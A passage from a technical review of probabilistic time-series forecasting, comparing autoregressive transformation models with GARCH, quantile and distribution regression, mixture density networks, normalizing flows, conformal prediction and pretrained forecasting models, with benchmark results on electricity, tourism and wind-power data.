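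GARCH models must also meet a condition that Straumann and Mikosch call invertibility. Because σ_t is not observed, the analyst has to reconstruct it from past data and an arbitrary starting value, and the effect of that value must die out. In the one-lag model, the error in σ_t² is multiplied by b at each step, so with b = 0.85 only 0.03% of it remains after 50 steps. Straumann and Mikosch found invertibility hard to establish for exponential GARCH, which models the logarithm of the variance, and left asymptotic normality for the general version open. An AT(p) model doesn't need this condition because its predictions depend only on p observed values.

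Gaussian quasi-likelihood loses efficiency when errors have heavy tails, so *On a new robust method of inference for general time series models* (Wang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a logistic likelihood instead. The resulting estimator is consistent if the errors have a finite first moment and asymptotically normal if they have a finite second moment. Its asymptotic normality therefore covers t distributions with between two and four degrees of freedom, for which the Gaussian method's normal theory fails. However, the logistic method requires symmetric errors and fixes their scale by a different condition. Under that condition, normal errors must have a standard deviation of about 1.75 instead of 1, so σ_t is no longer the conditional standard deviation.

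A forecast distribution can be wrong even when its mean and variance equations are correct. If the errors follow a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance 1, their 99.5% quantile is 3.12, but a normal forecast gives 2.58. The analyst can correct this in a second step by estimating the error distribution F_ε from the pooled standardised residuals.

A transformation model has the same protection in one case, when M = 1 and the base is normal. The AT(p) likelihood is then the Gaussian AR likelihood, so the lag coefficients are consistent for any independent errors with mean 0 and finite variance. With M > 1, the likelihood depends on averages of h(Y_t), which involve the whole distribution of Y_t, not just its mean and variance. If no combination of h, ρ and F_Z is correct, ρ̂ need not converge to a coefficient with a simple meaning.

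It usually still converges to something. Ling and McAleer's proof of consistency uses correct specification only to identify the maximiser of the expected log-likelihood with the truth. If the model is wrong but a single maximiser θ° exists, the same argument shows that θ̂ converges to θ°. This value minimises

E[ log f*(Y_t | past) − log f_θ(Y_t | past) ],

where f* is the true predictive density and f_θ the model's. The quantity is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected log score lost by using the wrong distribution. If several parameter values tie for the maximum, the estimates approach that set of values, as Hothorn and colleagues remark for independent data.

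The best approximation can still be poor. In the symmetric ARCH example, with a normal base and an h that satisfies h(−y) = −h(y), h(Y_t) and h(Y_{t-1}) are uncorrelated, so the best lag coefficient is zero. A longer series makes the estimate of that coefficient more precise but does not improve the approximation. An ARCH model fitted by Gaussian quasi-likelihood recovers the changing variance from the same data, even if its errors are not normal. The choice between the two kinds of model therefore depends partly on whether the error distribution or the dynamics are more likely to be wrong. A forecaster who is unsure about both cannot rely on either guarantee and needs to check coverage on later data.

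### Simulating parameter uncertainty

Parameter uncertainty matters most for extreme outcomes and after unusual histories. Suppose ρ = 0.6, the base is normal, h is known, and the analyst estimates ρ from 200 observations. The standard error of ρ̂ is about 0.057. If the latest transformed value is 0, the estimation error does not affect the next forecast. If that value is 2.5, two long-run standard deviations above the centre, the prediction of 1.5 has a standard error of 0.14. Averaging over that uncertainty widens the forecast interval by only 1%, but it raises the probability of an outcome more than three standard deviations above the prediction by about 10%.

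For a full model with many coefficients, it is easier to see how much the estimates vary by simulation than by algebra. Rügamer and colleagues propose a parametric bootstrap. They draw parameters from the limiting normal distribution, simulate a data set from the model for each draw, refit the model to each data set and compare the resulting densities.

As written, the procedure seems to count the estimation uncertainty twice. It draws parameters that already vary around θ̂ with the covariance of the estimator, and refitting to finite simulated data adds the same covariance again. This doubles the variance, so the bands are about 1.4 times as wide as they should be. Normal draws can also violate the increasing order of the Bernstein coefficients. For example, if the difference between two adjacent coefficients is estimated at 0.4 with a standard error of 0.3, it is negative in 9% of draws.

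The usual parametric bootstrap starts from the fitted parameters every time:

1. Take the first p observed values as given and simulate a series of length T from the fitted model.
2. Refit the model to the simulated series, with the same software and stopping rule. If the data determined M and p, repeat that choice as well.
3. Use the refitted parameters to compute the predictive distribution given the actual latest observations.
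4. Repeat the procedure several hundred times.

The spread of these distributions shows the parameter uncertainty, and their average is a single forecast that includes it. At the run times given earlier, 500 refits for a series of 1,000 observations take about four minutes with the plain implementation and more than four hours with the neural network. A faster alternative to refitting is to draw parameters from the estimated normal distribution and discard draws that violate the ordering. This is adequate when few constraints are near binding.

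Neither version can show that the model is wrong. If the true series has changing volatility and the fitted AT(p) model does not, every simulated series will also lack it, and the bands can be narrow even when the forecast is poor.

### Why neural networks lose these results

Fitting an AT(p) model with neural-network software does not by itself invalidate the theory, because the model still has one coefficient per lag and M + 1 Bernstein coefficients. The only concern is whether training reaches the maximum of the likelihood. Replacing the linear lag function with a neural network changes the model itself, so the theory may no longer apply.

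Such a network has many parameter values that give the same forecasts. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights doesn't change the forecasts, so a layer of 10 units has at least 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements. With the common rectified linear activation, which passes positive inputs on and sets negative ones to zero, multiplying the weights and bias entering a unit by any positive number and dividing the weights leaving it by the same number also leaves the forecasts unchanged. The likelihood is therefore constant along a continuous curve of parameter values, so the curvature matrix I has no inverse and the sandwich formula cannot be computed.

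Rügamer and colleagues acknowledge that deep extensions invalidate their inference because θ* may not be unique. Elsewhere they write that the theory covers nonlinear extensions in general, but that claim is too broad. The theory can cover a nonlinear lag function with identifiable parameters, such as a spline with a fixed number of coefficients, if the series is stationary and the other conditions hold.

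When different weights give the same predictive distribution, maximum likelihood guarantees less about the weights than about the forecasts. Those weights are equally useful to a forecaster, and the estimated distribution may still converge even though the weights do not. This convergence requires training to find a global maximum, and it does not provide standard errors. Refitting from several random starting values shows how much the forecasts depend on the optimiser, which is only one part of their uncertainty.

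## How transformation models relate to other probabilistic forecasting methods

A forecaster can describe a conditional distribution by its distribution function, quantiles, density or random draws. An AT(p) model estimates the transformation h and the lag coefficients, from which all four can be computed. Most alternatives model one of the four directly, so they need different restrictions and training criteria, and some do not provide a density or reliable tails.

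### Distribution regression and quantile regression

Distribution regression, which goes back to a 1995 paper by Foresi and Peracchi, estimates the distribution function one threshold at a time. The analyst picks thresholds y_1 < … < y_K, records whether each outcome stayed at or below them, and fits a separate binary regression for each. With one lag, the model is

P(Y_t ≤ y_k | past) = F_Z(α_k + β_k Y_{t-1}).

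This is a conditional transformation model estimated at K thresholds instead of as one curve. If β_k is the same at every threshold, the model reduces to a shift model with an untransformed lag. If β_k varies, the lag can change the shape of the distribution. For example, if the regressor is the absolute value of the lag, a large value yesterday can widen today's forecast around a fixed median, which an AT(p) model cannot do.

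But separate fits need not be consistent. Suppose F_Z is normal and the fitted probabilities of an outcome at or below 0 and 1 are Φ(−0.5 + 0.6y) and Φ(0.5 + 0.2y), where y is the latest value. When y is 0, these probabilities are 0.31 and 0.69. When y is 4, they are 0.97 and 0.90, so an outcome between 0 and 1 has a probability of −7%. Wang and colleagues note that such fits often need correcting afterwards, and that a good approximation may take many thresholds. The tails are also hard to estimate. With 500 observations, only about five fall below the 1% quantile, too few for a regression. In the version that Wang and colleagues describe, the thresholds run from the 2% to the 98% quantile, and the outermost fits determine the distribution beyond that range.

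Quantile regression, which Koenker and Bassett introduced in 1978, fixes the probability and estimates the value. A linear version with one lag is

q_τ(past) = a_τ + b_τ Y_{t-1},

and the analyst chooses the coefficients for each level τ to minimise the average pinball loss,

ρ_τ(e) = max(τe, (τ − 1)e), where e = y − q_τ.

Minimizing the expected pinball loss at level τ is the newsvendor problem with underage cost c_u = τ and overage cost c_o = 1 − τ, so the best forecast is the τ-quantile. The CRPS is twice the pinball loss averaged over all levels between 0 and 1.

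Quantile regression assumes no error distribution and lets the effect of the lagged value differ across quantile levels. An extreme outcome has limited influence because the slope of the loss does not depend on the size of the error. However, the fitted quantiles can cross. Suppose the median is 0.6y and the 95% quantile is 1.645 + 0.4y, where y is the lagged value. When y is 10, the median is 6 but the 95% quantile is only 5.6. Two lines with different slopes always meet, so if y can take any value, linear quantiles avoid crossing only when all their slopes are equal. The lagged value then shifts the distribution without changing its shape.

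An AT(p) model cannot produce crossing quantiles, which would make a single forecast contradict itself, because h is increasing. It also cannot produce two forecasts whose distribution functions cross, because the past enters through a single number. This second kind of crossing is not an error and occurs when one forecast is wider than the other. An AT(p) model also has a density at every point, whereas quantile regression gives quantiles only at the levels the analyst chose and needs an interpolation rule to compute a log score.

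### Mixture density networks

A mixture density network, an idea of Bishop's from 1994, models the density as a weighted sum of simple ones. A neural network computes the weights, centres and widths from the past:

f(y | past) = Σ_k π_k φ((y − μ_k)/σ_k)/σ_k,

where φ is the standard normal density and the weights π_k are positive and sum to 1. Training maximises the log score.

Such a network can represent both of the processes that an AT(1) model cannot. For the two-peaked autoregression, it needs two components with weights of ½, centres at 0.1Y_{t-1} ± 2 and widths of 1, so that both peaks move together as Y_{t-1} changes. For symmetric ARCH, one component with a changing width is enough. The distribution function is a sum of normal distribution functions with the same weights, and only the quantiles require a numerical search.

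The likelihood of a mixture model is harder to handle. If one component is centred on a single observation and its width shrinks to zero, the density there grows without limit, so the likelihood has no maximum unless the software sets a minimum width. The parameters are also not unique, because swapping two components leaves the forecast unchanged. The widest component determines the tails, and with normal components they decay as fast as those of an AT(p) model with a normal base.

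The number of components may matter less than expected. *Heads, Not Backbones* (2026) compared two, four, six and eight normal components on financial returns, using the same underlying network. The CRPS differed by at most 0.0003, less than the variation between training runs with different random seeds. The CRPS is not very sensitive to the far tails, so the comparison provides little evidence about them.

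### A transformation model is a one-step inverse flow

A normalizing flow connects the outcome to a simple variable Z through a chain of invertible functions. In the direction from data to Z, with K increasing functions T_1, …, T_K for a single outcome, it reads

Z = T_K(… T_2(T_1(Y))).

The density of Y is f_Z at the transformed value times the product of the K slopes. A transformation model is a flow with K = 1. Flow papers often describe how to generate Y from Z, whereas a transformation model specifies h, which maps Y to Z. Rügamer and colleagues point out that it is therefore a one-step inverse flow.

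For a time series, an autoregressive flow lets the past choose the function that it applies to the current value:

z_t = T(y_t; c(y_{t-1}, y_{t-2}, …)).

In the literature, T is called the "transformer" and c the "conditioner". This transformer is unrelated to the neural-network architecture of the same name. The transformer must be invertible in y_t, while the conditioner can be any function of the past. In an AT(p) model, the transformer is h minus a shift, and the conditioner is the lag function that computes the shift. (Rügamer and colleagues use "transformer" for h⁻¹, the same map in the opposite direction.) If the coefficients ϑ depend on covariates, the functions that compute them are also part of the conditioner.

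| Part of the flow | AT(p) model | Affine autoregressive flow, one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | h(y) − m, with one estimated curve h | exp(a) y + b, a straight line |
| Conditioner | m = Σ ρ_j h(y_{t-j}) | A network that computes a and b from the past |
| Forecast with a normal base | Φ(h(y) − m) | Normal with mean −b exp(−a) and standard deviation exp(−a) |

The affine flow in the last column is a Gaussian location-scale model. If the network returns exp(a) = ½ and b = −2, the forecast has mean 4 and standard deviation 2. The AT(p) model has a flexible transformer and a very simple conditioner, and the affine flow has the reverse.

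Adding layers does not remove this difference for a single outcome. A Bernstein polynomial can already approximate any continuous increasing function, so a second transformation would in principle add no flexibility to an AT(p) model. Composing linear functions only produces another linear function. More layers help when a flow models many values jointly, because later layers can combine values that earlier layers have transformed.

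*FLAME* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a pretrained forecasting model with 2 to 10 million parameters that applies a flow to a patch, a block of consecutive future values. Each layer multiplies a value by exp(a) and adds b, and a network computes a and b from the preceding values in the patch and a summary of the history. According to the paper's formulas, every layer processes the patch in the same order. Each value is therefore exactly normal given the preceding values, however many layers there are, because the whole chain of layers is linear in that value. Only forecasts further ahead can have other shapes, when they average over the values in between. Reversing the order between layers would remove this restriction.

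Flows are better at modeling long blocks or many series together, with an exact density and fast simulation. They lack the single coefficient per lag and the asymptotic theory, for the same reasons as any deep extension of an AT(p) model.

### Letting neural networks set the coefficients

Deep conditional transformation models keep the Bernstein polynomial and replace the simple conditioner. One neural network computes the shift β(x) and another the coefficients ϑ(x). To keep the coefficients in order for every input, the second network can return numbers γ_m(x) that set the steps between them:

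ϑ_m(x) = ϑ_{m-1}(x) + exp(γ_m(x)).

If x contains the latest p values of the series, this model can forecast the series without the AT(p) model's main restriction. It can widen the forecast around a fixed median, as symmetric ARCH requires, and can shift the two peaks of a forecast while keeping their weights equal. Covariates may include images or text. However, the model loses the closed form for forecasts several steps ahead, and the analyst can learn the effect of a lag only by plotting forecasts.

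A transformation model needs one fit where distribution regression needs K, and its probabilities cannot contradict each other. Wang and colleagues replaced distribution regression with a deep conditional transformation model for this reason, and in their simulations it was clearly more accurate when the covariates had complex effects. They also prove that, if the complexity of the network is held fixed, their final estimate, a slope between the ranks of parents and children, is asymptotically normal. This suggests that a summary of the forecast distribution can have a standard error even when individual network weights have no interpretation. However, their data are on families, and a time-series version would have to account for dependence over time.

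### Conformal prediction as an outer layer

Conformal prediction takes any forecaster and adjusts its intervals so that they cover the outcome often enough. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, sets aside n observations that the forecaster has not used for fitting:

1. Compute a score for each of them, such as the absolute error s_i = |y_i − ŷ_i|.
2. Sort the scores and let q be the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
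3. Issue the interval ŷ ± q for the next outcome.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. The interval then satisfies

P(Y_{n+1} lies in the interval) ≥ 1 − α,

even if the forecaster is badly wrong. The proof needs only that the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the lowest 90 with probability 0.9.

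Besher and colleagues stress that the coverage guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all histories, but not after any particular one or for several horizons at once. For a symmetric ARCH process and a point forecast of zero, the method gives an interval of almost constant width, so coverage is still too high after calm days and too low after turbulent ones.

For an AT(p) model, a better conformity score is |u_t − ½|, the distance of the PIT value from ½. If c is the cut-off calculated from these scores, the interval runs from the (½ − c)-quantile to the (½ + c)-quantile of the forecast. For a 90% interval, a correct model gives c ≈ 0.45. If the forecasts are too narrow, c might be 0.48, and the interval then runs from the 2% quantile to the 98% quantile. Its width still varies with the history as the model predicts.

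Serial dependence undermines the coverage guarantee, because large errors that follow large errors are not exchangeable. In an extreme case, the logarithm of the absolute error follows a random walk with symmetric, continuous steps. With 99 past scores and a target of 99%, q is the largest of them. The next score would exceed q with probability 1% under exchangeability, but for the random walk the probability is C(198, 99)/4⁹⁹, or 5.7%. A change in volatility can also reduce coverage. If normal errors become 1.5 times as large after the calibration period, a 90% interval covers only 73% of the outcomes.

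If the scores are dependent but stationary and ergodic, the long-run coverage still approaches the target as n grows. The guarantee for finite n is gone, however, and strong dependence makes n observations worth fewer. Gibbs and Candès proposed a different remedy in 2021, adaptive conformal inference, which changes the working level after every outcome:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers α_t and widens the next interval. Adding up these equations over T steps shows that the average miss rate differs from α by (α_1 − α_{T+1})/(γT) in absolute value. Since α_t cannot drift far outside the range from 0 to 1, the difference vanishes as T grows, whatever the dependence. With α_1 = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and T = 1,000, it is at most 1.9 percentage points. This is again an average over time, and the rule can meet it with intervals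 that are too wide in calm periods and too narrow in turbulent ones.

An AT(p) model has no such protection against a wrong F_Z or h, so adding a conformal layer is sensible when interval coverage matters. The layer can't replace the model, because the basic conformal method produces an interval at only one level, gives no density and explains nothing about the series.

### How pretrained models output a distribution

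Every method described so far can be fitted to a single series. A pretrained time-series model, or time-series foundation model, instead learns from a large collection of series and then forecasts a new one without further training. It takes the new series' recent history as input, much as a language model takes a prompt. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) groups these models by the form of their output. The table uses the same grouping and adds two models from 2026, Toto 2.0 and Timestral.

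| Output | How to obtain F(y) | Training criterion | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters of a density | Integrate the density | Log score | Lag-Llama, Moirai 1, Toto 1.0 |
| Probabilities of bins | Add up the bins below y | Log score of the bin | Chronos-T5, TabPFN-TS |
| Quantiles | Interpolate between the levels | Pinball loss | Chronos-2, TimesFM, Toto 2.0, Timestral |
| Simulated paths | Share of paths below y | Flow matching or denoising | Sundial, TimeDiT |

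The early models mostly used the first two forms. Lag-Llama (2023) returns the parameters of a Student t distribution, and the first Moirai (2024) those of a mixture. Chronos (2024) divides the range of values into bins and predicts the next bin as a language model predicts the next word. If s is the network's internal summary of the history, the probability of bin j is

p_j = exp(w_j·s + b_j) / Σ_k exp(w_k·s + b_k),

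a formula that *VAIOM* (2026) also uses for financial returns. Binned output is close to distribution regression, but all the probabilities are positive and sum to 1, so the cumulative sums cannot contradict each other. It can show any number of peaks. It cannot show detail within a bin or place probability beyond the last one.

Quantiles have since become the usual output of the leading models. Datadog dropped the Student t mixture used in its first Toto model because of numerical problems at larger model sizes. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mixture became unstable and diverged when predictions approached zero. The new model predicts nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, and sorts them to prevent crossing. It is trained with the pinball loss, whose slope depends on the direction of an error but not its size, and the team changed the optimiser partly for that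 reason.

*Timestral* (Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models from Mistral AI. The largest has 209 million parameters and led three major benchmarks in mid-October 2026. It predicts 21 quantiles, from 1% to 99%. The network computes the median, then adds running totals of positive steps to get the higher quantiles and subtracts them to get the lower ones, so the quantiles cannot cross.

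Both models also contain a transformation in the AT(p) sense. They standardise the history, apply the inverse hyperbolic sine,

arcsinh(v) = log(v + √(v² + 1)),

predict on the new scale and convert the quantiles back. The function is almost a straight line near zero and almost a logarithm far from it, so a value 100 standard deviations above the mean becomes 5.3. The outcome and its past thus go through the same increasing function, as in an AT(p) model, but the developers fixed its shape in advance and leave the rest to the network.

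The choice of output layer may affect calibration less than it affects training stability. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) trained several kinds of output layer on the same pretrained networks and found very similar calibration errors for quantiles, Student t distributions and mixtures. This result does not support the calibration advantage that Khwaja and colleagues attribute to quantiles, though they also credit quantiles with better stability.

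The outputs differ in how much they tell a user about rare events. Timestral's quantiles include the one-per-cent levee height, but Toto 2.0's stop at 90%. Both models require extrapolation for rarer levels. Simulated paths give only rough estimates for rare events unless there are many paths. In the benchmark study *It's TIME* (2026), models that output simulated paths generate 100 samples, so an estimated probability of 1% has a standard error of about one percentage point.

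Sample paths preserve the dependence between future values, which separate quantiles for each step omit. Sundial and TimeDiT gradually turn random noise into a path, Sundial through flow matching and TimeDiT by removing noise in steps. Adversarially trained generators also produce samples without an explicit density. An AT(p) model provides both paths and a density, but for a far narrower set of processes.

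For very long horizons, Timestral forecasts in blocks of up to 1,024 steps and treats the predicted medians of one block as data for the next. Toto 2.0 offers a similar option. As in the earlier two-step example, treating medians as data probably makes the intervals beyond the first block too narrow.

### What pretraining adds, and what recalibration can repair

In one respect pretrained models start ahead of a fitted AT(p) model. Petralia and colleagues explain that training on many series approximates a Bayesian forecast,

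p(future | past) = ∫ p(future | past, f) p(f | past) df,

where f stands for the process behind the series. The forecast averages over all processes that could plausibly have produced the history, so it includes a form of parameter uncertainty. With an AT(p) model, the analyst has to add this through a bootstrap. The difference is largest for a short series, from which maximum likelihood can learn little about h.

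The average depends on which processes the training data make plausible. Toto 2.0's larger base models were trained on 5.04 trillion data points, 57.5% of them artificial and the rest from Datadog's monitoring of its own computer systems. Timestral was trained first on artificial series alone and then on a mixture. If the training series vary too unpredictably, a model's forecasts for a regular series are too wide, and if they vary too little, its forecasts are overconfident. This prior is harder for a user to check than the assumptions of an AT(p) model, which can be written on one line.

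It is therefore essential to check the forecasts, and pooling the checks across horizons can hide errors. Suppose 95% of outcomes fall below the stated 90% quantile one step ahead and 85% do so two steps ahead. The share over both horizons is 90%, so the forecast looks perfect. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* proves that the pooled error is never larger than the average of the errors at each horizon. It also proves that this average is never larger than the error on a stricter measure, which checks outcomes separately for different values of the predicted quantile. Every tested pair of model and data set had a larger error on the stricter measure than on the pooled one.

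Recalibration corrects such errors without retraining. It estimates an increasing function R from past PIT values and replaces the forecast F(y) by

R(F(y)).

This is also a transformation model, with h = F_Z⁻¹ ∘ R ∘ F. The same study estimated R from the earliest 20% of the forecast windows and tested it on the later ones. Calibration by horizon improved for 62% of the pairs, and it improved most where it had been worst. But R is the same after every history. For example, if a forecaster always issues the long-run distribution of a symmetric ARCH series, the PIT values are already uniform, so R changes nothing.

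### Can a pretrained network fit an autoregression?

There is much less theory for pretrained models than for AT(p) models, but it includes one result about the same task. Wu, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Transformers and Their Roles as Time Series Foundation Models* that a transformer (the neural-network architecture) can fit an autoregression to any input series without changing its weights.

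The proof constructs weights with which the first layers copy each value's lags to its position, turning the series into a regression data set. Each later layer performs one step of gradient descent on the squared prediction error. A further theorem covers Gaussian maximum likelihood by adding two layers that compute the residuals and average their squares. The network then has estimates of the lag coefficients and the error variance that are close to the maximum likelihood values. The coefficients and variance are the parameters of a Gaussian AR model, which is an AT(p) model with M = 1 and a normal base.

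The error shrinks exponentially with depth, but more slowly when the lags are more strongly correlated. The construction needs about 2κ log(B/ε) layers for gradient descent, where ε is the permitted error, B is a bound on the initial error and κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the squared error. For two lags with a correlation of 0.6, κ is 1.6/0.4 = 4, and reducing the error a hundredfold takes 37 layers. At a correlation of 0.9, κ is 19 and the same reduction takes 175 layers. The network in the paper's experiments has 12 layers. So the construction shows that a network can fit an autoregression in principle, but not that real networks do it this way.

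The experiments are still consistent with the theorem. The team trained a Moirai network on 100 simulated autoregressive series, using squared error instead of a likelihood. As the input grew longer, the network's error fell towards the noise variance, much as it does for least squares. In one test with ten variables, more than it was trained on, the network needed less data than least squares. This is probably because it had learned in training which coefficients were likely, whereas least squares uses no such prior information.

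A second theorem bounds the error on new series. If the dependence within each series is weak, the excess error over the best network of the same size shrinks at the rate 1/√n, where n is the number of training series. This guarantee applies to the average over a population of series, whereas the AT(p) theorems apply to the parameters of one series as it grows longer and provide their standard errors. The 2025 paper extends its construction to nonlinear lag functions but not to an estimated transformation of the outcome, so whether a pretrained network can learn a new h from its input still has to be tested experimentally.

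## Measured forecast accuracy

Rügamer and colleagues compared the AT(p) model with four competitors on five standard data sets, using the log score of one-step forecasts. None of the competitors is a location-scale model whose mean and variance both depend on past values. Studies of household electricity, wind power and stock-market volatility provide some of the missing comparisons, mostly using models related to AT(p).

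### The AT(p) benchmark

The data cover electricity use by individual customers, exchange rates, hourly series from the M4 forecasting competition, tourism demand, and freeway lane occupancy around San Francisco. Most of the series have short training histories, based on the reported number of training values divided by the number of series.

| Data set | Series | Frequency | Training values per series |
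|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 370 | Hourly | 192 |
| Exchange rates | 8 | Daily | 4,881 |
| M4 | 414 | Hourly | 651 |
| Tourism | 366 | Monthly | 30 |
| Traffic | 963 | Hourly | 192 |

(For electricity, the stated dates cover only two days, which does not fit 192 hours. The dates are probably a misprint.)

One AT(p) model covers all the series in a data set, with a shared transformation h and a shift that contains up to three lags and a separate effect for each series. The model has no term for the hour or the month, although electricity use, traffic and tourism have strong cycles. The competing models differ from AT(p) in the information they use as well as in their form.

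| Model | Uses past values | Spread | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | Yes | Constant | Normal |
| Box–Cox | No | Constant on the transformed scale | Normal after a power transformation |
| Mean-variance network | No | Differs between series | Normal |
| Mixture density network | Yes, in the component centres | Follows from the components | Mixture of three normals |
| AT(p) | Yes, in the shift | Follows from the shift | Estimated |

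The next table gives the average log scores, with the standard deviation over ten random initialisations in brackets. ARIMA has only one run because its fit involves no randomness. The best score for each data set is in bold.

| Model | Electricity | Exchange rates | M4 | Tourism | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT(p) | −5.35 (0.01) | 3.50 (0.05) | **−6.72** (0.07) | **−9.38** (0.01) | **1.09** (0.33) |
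| Mixture density network | **−5.20** (0.01) | **4.02** (0.12) | −6.75 (1.17) | −77.8 (99.5) | 1.06 (0.02) |
| ARIMA | −5.44 | 0.37 | −573.11 | −9.78 | 0.23 |
| Box–Cox | −8.37 (0.00) | −0.69 (0.00) | −10.7 (0.00) | −11.5 (0.00) | 0.03 (0.00) |
| Mean-variance network | −9.51 (0.00) | −0.70 (0.00) | −12.0 (0.00) | −12.7 (0.00) | −0.25 (0.00) |

AT(p) has the best average on three data sets and the mixture density network on two, but AT(p) has a clear lead only on tourism, where some of the mixture network's runs evidently failed. On M4 and traffic, AT(p) leads by 0.03, which is much smaller than the standard deviation between runs (1.17 for the mixture network on M4 and 0.33 for AT(p) on traffic). The mixture network's leads of 0.15 on electricity and 0.52 on exchange rates are several times larger than the variation between runs. These standard deviations measure only the effect of random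 starting values, not how much the ranking would change in another test period.

AT(p) beats ARIMA on all five data sets. If its average log score is higher by d, the geometric mean of its density at the observed values is exp(d) times ARIMA's. This factor is 1.09 for electricity, 1.5 for tourism and 2.4 for traffic. Part of the advantage may come from pooling, since AT(p) is fitted to all 366 tourism series together, whereas each ARIMA model is fitted to one series with about 30 months of data.

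Lags matter more than the shape of the forecast distribution in these results. On electricity, AT(p) beats the Box–Cox model, which has no lags, by 3.02 and ARIMA by 0.09. On tourism, it beats them by 2.12 and 0.40.

### Averages that a few failures can dominate

ARIMA's average log score of −573 on M4 is a poor measure of how well it typically forecasts. For a normal forecast, the log score falls with the square of the forecast error, so one series can determine the average. Suppose 413 of the 414 series scored −6.7. The average would still be −573 if outcomes in the remaining series missed their forecasts by about 685 predicted standard deviations. This could happen if a series is almost constant in the training data and then starts to change. The median score across series would show whether ARIMA forecasts most of the series badly or only a few.

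The mixture network's tourism score has a similar problem, this time across training runs. If three of the ten runs scored about −236 and the other seven about −10, the mean would be −77.8 and the standard deviation a little over 100, close to the reported figures. The network may therefore have been competitive on tourism in most runs. Its instability is still a disadvantage for a user who trains it only once, and AT(p) had no comparable failure on any data set.

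ARIMA's exchange-rate score of 0.37 is suspicious for another reason. A correct normal forecast with standard deviation σ has an expected log score of −1.42 − log σ, so a score of 0.37 corresponds to a σ of about 0.17. If a rate near 0.8 moves by half a per cent a day, its daily standard deviation is only 0.004, and a random walk would score about 4.1. This check is rough because the eight rates differ in size, but ARIMA includes the random walk as a special case and should score much closer to 4 than to 0. The ARIMA forecasts may have been made from a single starting date instead of being updated with each new observation, since the listed forecast horizon for this data set is 1,219 days. The same check suggests that a random walk would also beat the AT(p) model's score of 3.50.

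The benchmark does not report CRPS, which is less distorted by extreme misses. However, CRPS values would have needed scaling before averaging, because the series with the largest values would otherwise dominate. The benchmark also tests only one-step-ahead forecasts, even though the standard horizons are 24 months for the tourism data and 48 hours for the M4 data.

The main weakness of the comparison with location-scale models is the choice of competitors. ARIMA uses past values to move the centre of the forecast but keeps the variance constant. The mean-variance network gives each series its own variance but ignores the series' recent values, so its forecast is no wider after a turbulent day than after a calm one. Rügamer and colleagues chose this network because a good score would suggest changing variance, but a bad score doesn't rule out changing variance, because the lack of recent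 values could explain the score on its own.

The mixture network comes closest to a model whose variance depends on past values, though it has no direct equation for the variance. If its components have different lag coefficients, their centres move closer together or further apart as the series changes, which changes the spread of the mixture.

### Household electricity: the same inputs for every model

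Arpogaus and colleagues made a fairer comparison with a location-scale model. They forecast the electricity use of Irish households one day ahead, with a separate distribution for each of the 48 half-hours. The inputs were the household's load over the previous seven days, the time and a holiday indicator. A neural network turned these inputs into the parameters of one of four forecasts:

- a normal distribution with a changing mean and variance,
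- a mixture of three normals,
- a Bernstein-polynomial transformation with M = 16,
- 99 quantiles, fitted by the pinball loss.

The normal forecast is a location-scale model in which both parameters depend on the past. The models used the same inputs and network design, so their differences in accuracy come mainly from the form of the distribution.

The table shows results for models trained on 1,091 households and tested on other households in a later period. The scores are averages over ten runs. The log score appears to be a total over the 48 half-hours, and the CRPS is a percentage of the normalised load range. The baseline uses the distribution of all households' past loads at the same time point, rather than the household's own history.

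| Forecast | Log score, fully connected network | Log score, convolutional network | CRPS, fully connected | CRPS, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein transformation | 139.3 | 142.4 | 1.443 | 1.426 |
| Mixture of three normals | 135.0 | 135.8 | 1.464 | 1.541 |
| Normal, changing mean and variance | 104.1 | 103.3 | 1.660 | 1.659 |
| Baseline | 114.8 | 114.8 | 1.886 | 1.886 |

With the convolutional network, the transformation improved the log score by 39 over the normal forecast, or about 0.8 per half-hour, and reduced the CRPS by 14%. Letting the variance respond to the past was therefore not enough for these data. Household load cannot be negative, and its distribution is often skewed, with several peaks. The normal model's forecasts were in roughly the right region but had the wrong shape, and they had a better CRPS than the baseline but a worse log score.

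The mixture of three normals achieved most of the improvement without a transformation. In log score, it achieved 83% of the gain with the convolutional network and 88% with the fully connected one. In CRPS, it achieved about half the gain with the convolutional network and 90% with the fully connected one.

Quantile regression did slightly better than the transformation when there was enough data. Its average pinball loss was 1.393 against the transformation's 1.428 with the fully connected network, and 1.400 against 1.411 with the convolutional one. After training on only 363 households, quantile regression did much worse, with a loss of 1.625 against 1.479 with the convolutional network, and only two of its ten runs with the fully connected network converged. Arpogaus and colleagues suggest that the smooth Bernstein basis, which needs fewer parameters than 99 quantiles, is less prone to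 overfitting.

These results do not carry over directly to AT(p). In the household model, every coefficient of the transformation depends on the inputs, so the past can change the location, spread and shape separately. An AT(p) model would have to make all those changes through a single shift. The location-scale model was also restricted to normal errors. A version with an estimated error distribution would have shown how much of the gain in accuracy requires a shape that changes over time.

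### Wind power: a small gain after taking logarithms

Pappert and Joe (2026), in *Copula-Based Time Series for Non-Gaussian and Non-Markovian Stationary Processes*, tested a model much closer to AT(p). They estimated the long-run distribution of daily German wind power with a kernel density estimate (a smoothed histogram) and described the dependence over time with copulas. With Gaussian copulas, their model is an AT(p) model with a normal base and added moving-average terms, except that they estimated the transformation before the dependence.

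Before fitting any model, they took the logarithm of production plus one and removed a trend and two cycles, one yearly and one of 1,600 days. They used two years of data for training, one for choosing the models and one for testing. The table shows their negative log-likelihoods for the test year, converted to average log scores per day.

| Model | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian ARMA | −1.040 | 0.391 |
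| Estimated distribution, Gaussian copulas | −1.021 | 0.389 |
| Estimated distribution, t copula at the first lag | −1.020 | 0.389 |
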